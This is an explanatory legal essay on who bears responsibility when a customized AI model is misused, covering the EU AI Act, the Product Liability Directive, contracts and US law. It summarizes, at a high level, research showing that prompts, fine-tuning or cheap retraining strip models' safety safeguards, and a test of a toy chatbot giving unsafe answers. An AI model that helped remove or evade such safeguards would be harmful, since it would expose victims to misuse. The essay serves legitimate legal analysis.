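# Who Is Legally Responsible When a Customized AI Model Is Misused

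## The parties, the ways of customizing a model, and the kinds of legal responsibility

Most businesses that sell an AI product adapt a model that another company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, has trained. They might adapt it to answer a bank's customers or to speak through a child's toy. If somebody uses the adapted product to do harm, at least two companies have shaped the model's behavior, and a court or regulator has to decide which of them is legally responsible. No single law in the European Union or the United States settles this. The relevant rules are in the EU's AI Act of 2024, in product-liability and negligence law, in the contracts between the companies and, in the United States, in Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them.

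### From the original developer to the victim

The *original developer* is the company that first trained the model. A *customizer* is anyone else who changes how the model behaves by giving it instructions, adding data, training it further or removing its safeguards. A *deployer*, as defined in the AI Act, uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity, as a clinic does when it puts a purchased chatbot on its website. The *end user* types the request. The *victim* suffers the harm, and may be the end user or someone who never used the system.

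One company can have several of these roles. A clinic that writes its own instructions for the chatbot is both customizer and deployer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, also describe chains in which several customizers work in sequence or side by side. The names for these roles vary, which causes a good deal of confusion. Reed and colleagues call the business that adapts a model the "deployer", as is common in everyday writing. Under the AI Act, that business may instead be a "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

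### Four ways of customizing a model

Who holds a model's *weights* mainly determines how much a customizer can change and how much the original developer can still see. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns a request into an answer. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers usually sells access through an API, a connection over which the customer's software sends requests and receives answers. If the company publishes the weights instead, the model is an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and alter. The first three rows of the table assume that the original developer runs the model.

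| Way of customizing | What the customizer changes | Who holds the weights | Who can monitor use or cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions to the model | Original developer | Original developer and customizer |
| Retrieval | Documents the model consults before answering | Original developer | Original developer and customizer |
| Fine-tuning through the API | The weights, by further training on the customizer's data | Original developer, which also keeps the altered version | Original developer and customizer |
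| Fine-tuning of downloaded weights | The weights, without any need for permission | The customizer, and anyone who takes a copy | The customizer, for as long as it alone runs the model; nobody, once copies circulate |

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the methods in much the same order. At the far end they add distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

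A system prompt does not change the model's weights, and how much it can change the model's behavior depends on what the original developer leaves adjustable. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither business customers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. These limits do not always hold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which prompts alone got past the safety controls of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

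The original developer can still act when it learns of a problem. The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a US consumer organization, tested a talking teddy bear called Kumma, made by the company FoloToy, and found that it would discuss sexual topics in graphic detail and explain where to find dangerous objects. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had suspended the toymaker and that it monitors every business that uses its API. The suspension ended OpenAI's involvement, but AFP later reported, citing FoloToy's website, that the bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

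With retrieval, the customizer supplies documents, and software passes the relevant extracts to the model along with each question. In Hacker and Holweg's example, a maintenance assistant draws on outdated manuals and endangers the workers who follow its advice. The original developer could in principle see the extracts pass through its API, but it would have no way of knowing that the manuals no longer matched the machine.

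Fine-tuning through an API changes the model more deeply, because it produces new weights. The customizer uploads examples, the original developer trains the model on its own computers, and the customizer then pays to use a model that it cannot inspect or download. The customizer also depends on the developer to keep the base model available. Under OpenAI's retirement schedule, when the company shuts down a base model, every version fine-tuned from it shuts down too. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that date is January 14, 2027. OpenAI is also ending self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until their base models retire, so questions about who is responsible for them will remain after the service closes.

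Once the weights are on someone else's computer, the original developer cannot shut the model off. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, note that developers of such models often lack any practical means to detect or remedy misuse. A hosting site can take down a model's page, but it cannot recall the copies. Monitoring is also a large task, since by early 2025 Hugging Face, the main hosting site, held more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. However, Williams and colleagues point out that a customizer who has the weights may be better placed to find and fix the risks it has created than one who works through an API.

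### Three cases

Three hypothetical cases serve here to test each body of law.

In Case A, a business runs a fiction-writing service on a model accessed through an API. The business uses the system prompt to relax the model's default caution about violent themes. The original developer allows this change. A user exploits it to produce threats against a real person and sends them to her.

In Case B, a business fine-tunes a model on its own records through the original developer's API, hoping only for better answers. The training also makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Nobody at the business intended this or tested for it. A user gets help that the original model would have refused to give, and injures someone.

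In Case C, a person downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards using little computing power, and republishes the result. Someone with no connection to that person or the original developer then downloads the altered model and uses it to commit a crime.

Cases B and C rest on experimental findings. Williams and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened the safety training of both open-weight models and models behind an API. They also cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that cheaply undid a model's safety training and left its abilities largely intact. The models tested are now several generations old, so these experiments show that the problem is real but not how bad it is today. But in 2025 Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They suspected this was because the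 causal link is hard to prove and journalists seldom investigate which model an application used or whether anyone had altered it.

### Duties to a regulator, liability to a victim, and contracts

In all three cases the end user is the most obvious wrongdoer, and prosecutors can charge him if the police can find him. The legal responsibility of the companies and other people behind the model is harder to determine, and it comes in three kinds.

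Some duties are owed to a regulator and apply whether or not anyone is hurt. For example, the AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the market to document them, and regulators can fine those that don't. Whether a customizer has such duties depends on legal tests for who counts as a provider.

Liability to a victim arises only after harm. The victim sues for compensation, usually on the ground that the product was defective or that a company was careless, and has to link the loss to that failing. Hacker and Holweg stress that people often confuse this liability with regulatory compliance. A company may comply with the Act and still owe damages, or breach it without injuring anyone.

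Finally, contract terms set what the companies owe each other. Two kinds matter most for misuse. A *usage policy* lists what the customer and its users may not do with the model. An *indemnity* is a promise by one party to cover the other's costs if an outsider sues.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the business customer to follow the usage policy and make sure its users do. If either breaks it, Anthropic may suspend access. If an outsider sues Anthropic over a use that broke the policy, or over anything the customer or its users typed in, the customer must defend the case and pay the judgment, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of contract. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement requires the customer to cover any claim related to the application it built, even if nobody broke a rule.

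Suppose a court orders OpenAI to pay $1 million to someone whom a user injured with the help of a customizer's app. Under that agreement, the customizer must reimburse OpenAI for the full amount. The customizer gets much less protection in return. Both companies indemnify their customers against intellectual-property claims but not injury claims. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw that protection for a model's output if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. Both companies also cap most other liability between the parties at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, but the cap does not apply to indemnities. A customizer that spent $50,000 in a year could therefore recover no more than $50,000 from the original developer in an ordinary contract claim, yet still owe it $1 million. If the customizer is a start-up with no assets or insurance, it cannot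 pay the indemnity, and the original developer bears the loss.

### What a contract cannot do

A usage policy and an indemnity shift costs only between the parties who agreed to them. The contract between the two companies does not bind the woman who received the threats in Case A, because she never agreed to it. For defective products, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) explicitly requires member states to ensure that no contract term limits or excludes a company's liability to the injured person. A company that has compensated the victim may then pursue the other liable companies under national law, and an indemnity can matter a great deal then.

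Regulators can also disregard the parties' labels. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) explains that a contract can divide tasks and remedies but cannot determine a company's status under the Act if the facts point to a different role. A business that meets the test for a provider remains one even if its license agreement calls it a user.

Contracts can still help a company meet its regulatory duties. The AI Act does not require a customizer to tell the original developer what it has changed, although the original developer may need that information to keep its own documentation accurate. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's note for companies in this position, therefore recommends that original developers use their licenses to require prompt reports of any fine-tuning, audit rights, limits on permitted changes, and an indemnity for fines they incur because of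 the customizer's breach. The regulator can still choose whom to fine, whatever the indemnity says. Under the Act, the EU's AI Office is also to draw up voluntary model contract terms for companies along the supply chain. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a paper from November, reports that the office had not yet published them.

For open-weight models, there may not even be a contract. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% referred to a usage policy, while 61.4% carried permissive open-source licenses, which let anyone use, change and pass on the model for almost any purpose. A usage policy published alongside such a license conflicts with it, because the license already permits what the policy tries to forbid. US courts have also been reluctant to enforce terms that users could reach through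 a link but never had to accept. In Case C, the criminal downloaded the model from someone other than the original developer and may never have seen the original terms. The original developer cannot suspend anyone's access and probably has no one to recover its costs from.

### Who knows the model and who knows the use

All these rules face the difficulty that no single party has all the relevant knowledge and control. The original developer knows the model best, because it chose the training data, ran the safety tests and has seen how the model fails. It can also correct a weakness once for every customer, at least while it holds the weights. These are reasons to place responsibility with the original developer. But the customizer knows who the users are, what they are likely to ask, and what happens if an answer is wrong. An original developer with thousands of business customers cannot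 foresee each of those settings, which is a reason to place responsibility with the customizer.

Neither the original developer nor the customizer has full knowledge of the risks. Reed and colleagues observe that customizers are often smaller and less technically capable than original developers, yet adapt the model for the settings in which harm occurs. One company may keep its knowledge of a risk secret for commercial reasons, or the risk may arise only when two companies' work interacts. Reed and colleagues conclude that placing the full burden on any one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Microsoft, which has an interest in the answer, helped fund their research, but their description of what each party knows fits all three cases well enough.

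Hacker and Holweg treat each answer from a customized model as the joint product of the original developer and the customizer, and the customizer's share grows as the changes go deeper. To separate the two contributions, they suggest keeping a copy of the unaltered model and giving it the same request. If the original refuses and the customized version complies, it is reasonable to trace the fault to the customization.

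In Case B, this comparison would show that the fine-tuning caused the refusals to weaken, but not who ought to have noticed. The customizer can fairly reply that the original developer ran the training on its own computers and knew far more about how such training can go wrong. Case A raises a similar doubt, because the original developer decided which defaults a system prompt could loosen. In Case C, the comparison would point to the person who removed the safeguards, but that person may be anonymous or unable to pay, and the company with the money lost control of the model when it published the weights.

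## What the EU AI Act requires of original developers, customizers and deployers

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained network, while a system is the finished product that people use, such as a chatbot. The model rules apply only to *general-purpose* models, which can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many different systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, under which a model normally qualifies if it can produce language or turn text into images or video, and if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the amount of computation used.

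### Duties for models and duties for systems

Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose model, which is normally the original developer. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also tell businesses that build on its model what the model can and cannot do. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, that information includes the acceptable use policy.

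Article 55 adds safety duties for providers of models with *systemic risk*, the most capable class. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate others. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers who release a model under an open-source license are exempt from the documentation duties in Article 53, unless the model has systemic risk.

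For AI systems, providers of *high-risk* systems have the heaviest duties. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The provider must manage the risks, document the system and put it through a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements. Providers of other systems mainly have transparency duties under Article 50, such as marking AI-generated output in a form that software can read.

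Deployers have lighter duties. Article 26 requires a business that uses a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and have people oversee it, among other things. Article 50 adds some disclosure duties, for example about deepfakes.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. The two institutions agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026, and it entered into force on July 27. The dates below come from the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

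| Role under the Act | Typical example | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | A company that trains a model and sells access to it | Article 53, plus Article 55 if the model has systemic risk | Since August 2, 2025; for models already on the market then, from August 2, 2027 |
| Provider of an AI system | A business that sells a chatbot built on another company's model | Article 50, plus the high-risk rules if the purpose is high-risk | Article 50 since August 2, 2026; high-risk rules from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products |
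| Deployer | A clinic that uses a purchased chatbot | Article 50, plus Article 26 if the system is high-risk | The same dates as for system providers |

Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the model duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a recall and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A business that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office that the original developer has broken the rules. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office supervises those made by the same corporate group as the model, with some exceptions.

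Original developers can show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of specific measures. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the Article 55 duties, so it matters mainly for the most capable models. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral among the companies that have committed to the Code. For companies that commit, the European Commission will focus on checking that they keep to the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of the steps they have taken under it. A company that does not commit must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act and can expect more requests for information, including about modifications to its models.

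Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. Only a formal European standard would do that, and European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

### Why most customizers are providers of systems

A business that builds a product on another company's model is usually a *downstream provider*, meaning the provider of a system that contains a model, and not merely a deployer. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sold a platform of chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company had written its own prompts, connected the chatbots to its customers' documents and put its own brand on the result. It worried that this also made it the provider of GPT-4. Endal and colleagues concluded that it was a downstream provider with none of the duties of a model provider, because it had not significantly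 changed the model's risks.

Companies read the rules differently. Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform runs AI agents for banks and insurers, adds prompts and retrieval to other companies' models. With a law firm's help, it concluded that for most clients it was only a distributor, meaning a company that passes on someone else's product. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, under which a business that builds a model into a system and markets that system may be the system's provider.

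Hacker and Holweg take a stricter view of branding, arguing that a business offering "PromptCompany-GPT" should count as the provider of the underlying model because the name suggests the business helped develop it. An invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would not suggest this. But a provider must also have developed the model or had it developed, so a new label alone probably doesn't make a business the provider.

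A business can become a model's provider without modifying the model. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the European Commission considers the provider to be the business that obtains the model elsewhere, builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU.

### When a customizer takes over a high-risk system

Article 25(1) makes a business the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow, in three situations:

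- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. The retailer then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would be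 one if the retailer only retrained the system on last year's applications or adjusted the scoring through the vendor's own settings.

The vendor can influence which changes count, because those it foresaw and assessed in advance do not. The more possible changes its assessment covers, the less often its customers have to do a new one.

A company can change an AI system's purpose without any technical work. In another of CERRE's examples, a company uses a general-purpose chatbot system through an API to rank job applicants by their CVs. Because recruitment is a high-risk use, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it added only a prompt template. Hacker and Holweg go further, arguing that a personnel department that runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening becomes a provider immediately, even if a person checks the results. CERRE is less sure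 about staff who use a general assistant to summarize CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. It warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

The original provider must then help the new one with information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) separately requires companies that supply components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give, with no such exception. CERRE therefore finds it unclear whether a developer that forbids high-risk uses could still have to help a business that ignores the ban. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

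All of this depends on the purpose the business gives the system. The business does not become the provider of a high-risk system just because a user uses a harmless product to commit a crime.

### The one-third test for modified models

Article 25 does not mention customizers who alter a general-purpose model. Recital 109, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, indicates only that a provider's duties after fine-tuning should be limited to the modification. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a customizer counts as the provider of the altered model only when its work significantly changes how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. The main sign of such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

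This is a very high threshold. The European Commission explains that training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters about the same, so a customizer would need about a third as much data as the original developer used to cross the threshold. A business that trains a model on its own records will use far less.

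Suppose the original developer used 3×10^26 FLOP for training. A customizer that knows or can estimate this figure becomes a provider if its own training takes more than 10^26 FLOP. The guidelines explain how to estimate training compute from the hardware used or from the model's design.

A fallback threshold applies only if the customizer cannot be expected to know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24, which is one thirtieth of the threshold under the main rule in this example. For other general-purpose models, it is one third of 10^23 FLOP.

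A customizer that uses 10^25 FLOP to modify this model is far below the threshold if it knows how much compute was used to train the original. If it can neither learn nor estimate that figure, the fallback applies, and the same modification uses three times the threshold. An original developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its customers more likely to have duties of their own.

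A customizer that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training data summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The customizer must then notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties, including safety testing and incident reporting.

The guidelines also do not settle who counts as the modifier when a customizer fine-tunes a model through an API. The Commission says in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor. The original developer usually holds the weights and runs the training in such cases, so it may count as the modifier even though the customizer chose the data.

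### The objection that small changes can be dangerous

The amount of computing power used for a change is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is, as the experiments behind Cases B and C show. The one-third test also can't assess changes made through system prompts and retrieval, because they involve no training.

Hacker and Holweg argue that customizers can become model providers under the Act. In their example, an organization takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech from a site such as 4chan. If customizers never became providers, the organization would owe no safety duties for the much riskier model it had made. The original developer would owe none for the change either, because it had not done the fine-tuning. The rules for deployers of high-risk systems would not apply, because an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk.

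The one-third test contradicts that argument in principle, but it can produce the same result. Fine-tuning on hate speech might take a tiny fraction of the original compute, so the organization would normally stay below the threshold, and nobody would owe new model duties for the fine-tuned version. The original developer would still have to assess the systemic risks of its own model, which could include the risk that others will retrain it for harm. But it would not have to test the fine-tuned version and might not know it exists.

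The European Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy, but it wanted a test that small companies could apply easily. Someone who has fine-tuned a model can usually count the computing power used, while measuring how every risk has changed is much harder and may be beyond a small business. The Commission also reasons that a customizer who makes a very large modification should have its own duties, because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how that modification will change the model's systemic risk. This implies that the original developer should anticipate the effects of smaller modifications. The Commission expects few customizers to cross the threshold today but more to do so as they spend more on training, and it may revise the test.

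The test's clarity helps the thousands of businesses that make harmless changes, but the test will miss many of the modifications most likely to lead to misuse, because removing safeguards takes little computing power. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose also checking a modification's likely consequences.

In principle, the Commission could act against a dangerous modification below the threshold. Endal and colleagues stress that one third is only an indicator and that what matters is whether the model has changed significantly. But the European Commission takes a more rigid line in its answers to common questions, saying that customizers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning. Both documents cover only the AI Act, so a customizer below the threshold may still have to compensate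 a victim under the revised Product Liability Directive.

### The new ban on sexual deepfakes

The Digital Omnibus divides responsibility much more directly for one kind of misuse. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a new prohibition, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

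The recitals to the Omnibus explain what each party must do. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Those measures must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass the safeguards "without significant technical modification". A provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by running it on its own website, may also have to monitor for misuse. When someone reports that users have bypassed the safeguards, the provider must fix the problem as far as is reasonable, given how it released the system.

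A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so a business that uses a badly protected system for lawful work does not break it, even if the system produces a forbidden image by accident.

The ban has no compute threshold. A provider's obligations under it depend instead on what the provider could foresee and can still control. The ban does not cover threats, fraud or help with weapons. It applies to AI systems, so it may not cover model weights on their own.

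### How the Act applies to the three cases

In Case A, the business that runs the fiction-writing service is a downstream provider. Fiction writing is not a high-risk use, so its main duty is transparency under Article 50. The business has not trained the model, so the one-third test does not make it a model provider. The original developer must meet its Article 53 duties and, if the model has systemic risk, its Article 55 duties. A systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models and able to spread widely, so one user's threats against one woman hardly qualify. The threats could still reach her even if both companies complied fully with the Act. If the user acted privately, he is not a deployer and falls under criminal law instead.

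In Case B, the business is again a downstream provider, and its fine-tuning used far less than one third of the original compute, so it has no duty under Article 55 to check whether the training weakened the model's refusals. Because the original developer held the weights, the Commission might treat the fine-tuning as the developer's own modification. The altered version would then remain part of the same model, and the developer's continuing duties would cover it. If that model has systemic risk and the victim's injury is serious, the developer may also have to report the incident to the AI Office. If the business had instead fine-tuned the model to select job applicants, it would have to meet the high-risk rules from December 2027, however little computing power it had used.

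In Case C, the person who removes the safeguards uses too little computing power to reach the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change significantly increased the model's systemic risk. It would also have to show that the person supplied the model "in the course of a commercial activity", which the Act requires even when the model is free. A hobbyist who posts an altered model anonymously might not meet that condition, and the Commission might never identify them.

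The original developer in Case C keeps its Article 55 duties if its model has systemic risk, despite the open license. Its risk assessment should cover attempts to remove the safeguards. If the criminal used the altered model to make sexual images of a real person, the new ban might also apply. But if cheap retraining counts as a "significant technical modification", the original developer probably did not have to guard against it in advance under the ban.

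## Who pays the victim: product liability, negligence and Section 230

A victim who wants compensation needs a defendant who is both liable and able to pay. The user who caused the harm is usually liable but often has no money, so the victim's lawyer will consider suing the companies behind the model. In the EU, the most promising claim is often under the revised Product Liability Directive, because a company can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was careful. In the United States, the claim rests mainly on state law, and the company may argue that Section 230 bars it.

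### The EU's new rules on defective software

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) into national law. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that first reach the EU market after December 8. Many states are likely to be late. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), writing on a blog for defense lawyers, counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Germany has since finished too, so at least four of the 27 are ready. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that Austria's parliament had not received a government bill as of December 4. A directive binds only states, so a victim in a late state generally cannot rely on it directly against a company and has to use existing national law.

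Products already on the market stay under the old rules. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. This could matter a great deal for models that companies keep updating.

The directive settles an old dispute by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. The recitals name AI systems but not AI models. However, a *component* can be any intangible item built into a product or connected with it, so a model that a chatbot uses through an API seems to qualify.

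A customizer that sells such a chatbot is therefore the manufacturer of the whole product and is liable even for defects in the model. The original developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the chatbot defective. Their liability is *joint and several*, meaning the victim can recover the whole loss from either company, leaving the companies to settle their shares between themselves. The original developer has a defense if the defect comes from the chatbot's design or from the customizer's instructions.

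### When changing a model makes someone its manufacturer

A customizer also counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially. Where product-safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

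Removing a model's safeguards clearly increases the risk. However, a careful developer will have foreseen in its risk assessment that somebody might remove them, so whoever removes them could argue that the modification was not substantial. The wording allows this argument, although it would be odd if the developer's diligence protected the modifier.

The European Commission's one-third compute test could produce the same result if a court borrowed it from the AI Act, since hardly any fine-tuning would meet it. Hacker and Holweg argue that whoever becomes a new provider under the Act should also become a new manufacturer under the directive. That would be simpler for businesses, but it would protect victims only if the shared test were based on danger as well as compute, as their proposal is.

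A modifier escapes liability if it proves that the defect lay in a part of the product that its changes did not affect. This rule is easy to apply to a bicycle with new brakes but much harder to apply to a neural network, because fine-tuning on business records can change how the model answers questions about weapons. The best evidence would probably be the comparison with the unaltered model that Hacker and Holweg suggest, and the modifier would have to show that both versions give the same harmful answer.

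The original developer's liability depends largely on control. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that probably arose after it supplied the product. It loses this defense if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within its control, which includes authorizing the modification or being able to supply updates. A developer that uses its own computers to fine-tune a model for a customer has authorized the modification and can usually supply updates.

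The answer is less clear for open-weight models. A permissive license authorizes anyone to modify the model, so on a literal reading every later modification is within the developer's control. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer does not consent to added components merely by making them technically possible or failing to prohibit them, which suggests a narrower reading, at least for those components. I expect courts to hesitate to find that a company controls copies it cannot reach.

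### Which harms count, and what the victim must prove

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and to data, unless the data is used for work at all. Only individuals can claim, not companies. Lost money, invasions of privacy and discrimination alone are not grounds for a claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company selling such an agent under its own brand in the EU would be liable without fault if the agent injured someone, but not if it lost their savings.

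A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as the predictable behavior of children. It is uncertain how far this extends to criminal misuse. A company will argue that a model is no more defective for writing fluent text than a kitchen knife is for being able to stab. The victim will reply that the public expects a chatbot to refuse certain requests, especially when its developer advertises that it does.

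If the victim wins that argument, the criminal's involvement does not reduce the company's liability. Article 13 applies this rule whenever a defective product and a third party's act together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, which is close to what a user does when he uses deceptive prompts to get around a model's safeguards.

The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act's ban on sexual deepfake systems could therefore help a victim who suffered psychological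 injury.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut each of these presumptions. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their proposals, which may make it easier for victims to bring claims there.

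A company can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defense looks poor when the defect is that fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, because researchers had published that problem by 2023.

### The gap left by the AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped victims who sue for carelessness under national law by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. A person who loses money to an AI-written fraud, or who wants to sue a business that merely used a system, has to prove fault and causation under ordinary national rules.

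*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. But fines under the Act do not compensate victims. A stronger reply would be that the Product Liability Directive has not yet had time to work.

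Even if it works well, it may not cover harm that a model causes during testing, before any company has put the model on the market. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have brought this issue into the debate.

### The case against an original developer in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law, and the details vary. In general, a victim who sues the original developer over a defective model has to establish four points:

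1. The model is a product.
2. It was defective when the developer supplied it.
3. The developer could have foreseen the later alteration or misuse.
4. The criminal's act did not break the causal chain between the defect and the injury.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* gave some support to victims who argue that an AI app is a product. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations.

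US courts have long been reluctant to treat information as a product, which gives developers a defense. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide by readers who had become gravely ill after relying on it. If a model gives a user instructions for hurting someone, its developer will argue that the answer, like the guide, is information and not a product. The victim has a stronger claim if she bases it on a missing safeguard.

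To show that the model was defective, the victim typically needs to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. If a customizer weakened the safeguards, the developer will say that the model was safe when it was released. The victim can answer that safeguards so easy to weaken were badly designed, but she then needs an expert who can describe better ones. For open-weight models, the obvious alternative is to keep the weights private, but a developer would call that a different product.

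A developer whose model is part of another company's product can also argue that it only supplied a component. Under the usual US rule, the supplier of a component that is not itself defective is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia made a claim under this rule against Google, where Character's founders had worked on language models before starting the company. The judge found it plausible that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app, and let the claim proceed.

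An original developer that sells API access on standard terms is in a better position than Google was. It weakens that position if its engineers help design the customer's product, and perhaps also if it runs the customer's fine-tuning. The court never reached a final decision in *Garcia*, because Character and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with the plaintiff and several other families. The case also did not involve a model that an unrelated customizer had altered.

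Foreseeability is probably the easiest point for the victim to prove. In their usage policies, developers list the crimes they expect users to attempt, and they also publish tests of how their safeguards fail. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect plaintiffs' lawyers to read AI executives' public warnings to juries. They also report the companies' likely response, that they spoke openly about the dangers and worked to reduce them. One drawback of using candor as evidence is that company lawyers may then advise saying less about risks. And knowing in general that people misuse models does not prove that a developer should have foreseen a particular alteration.

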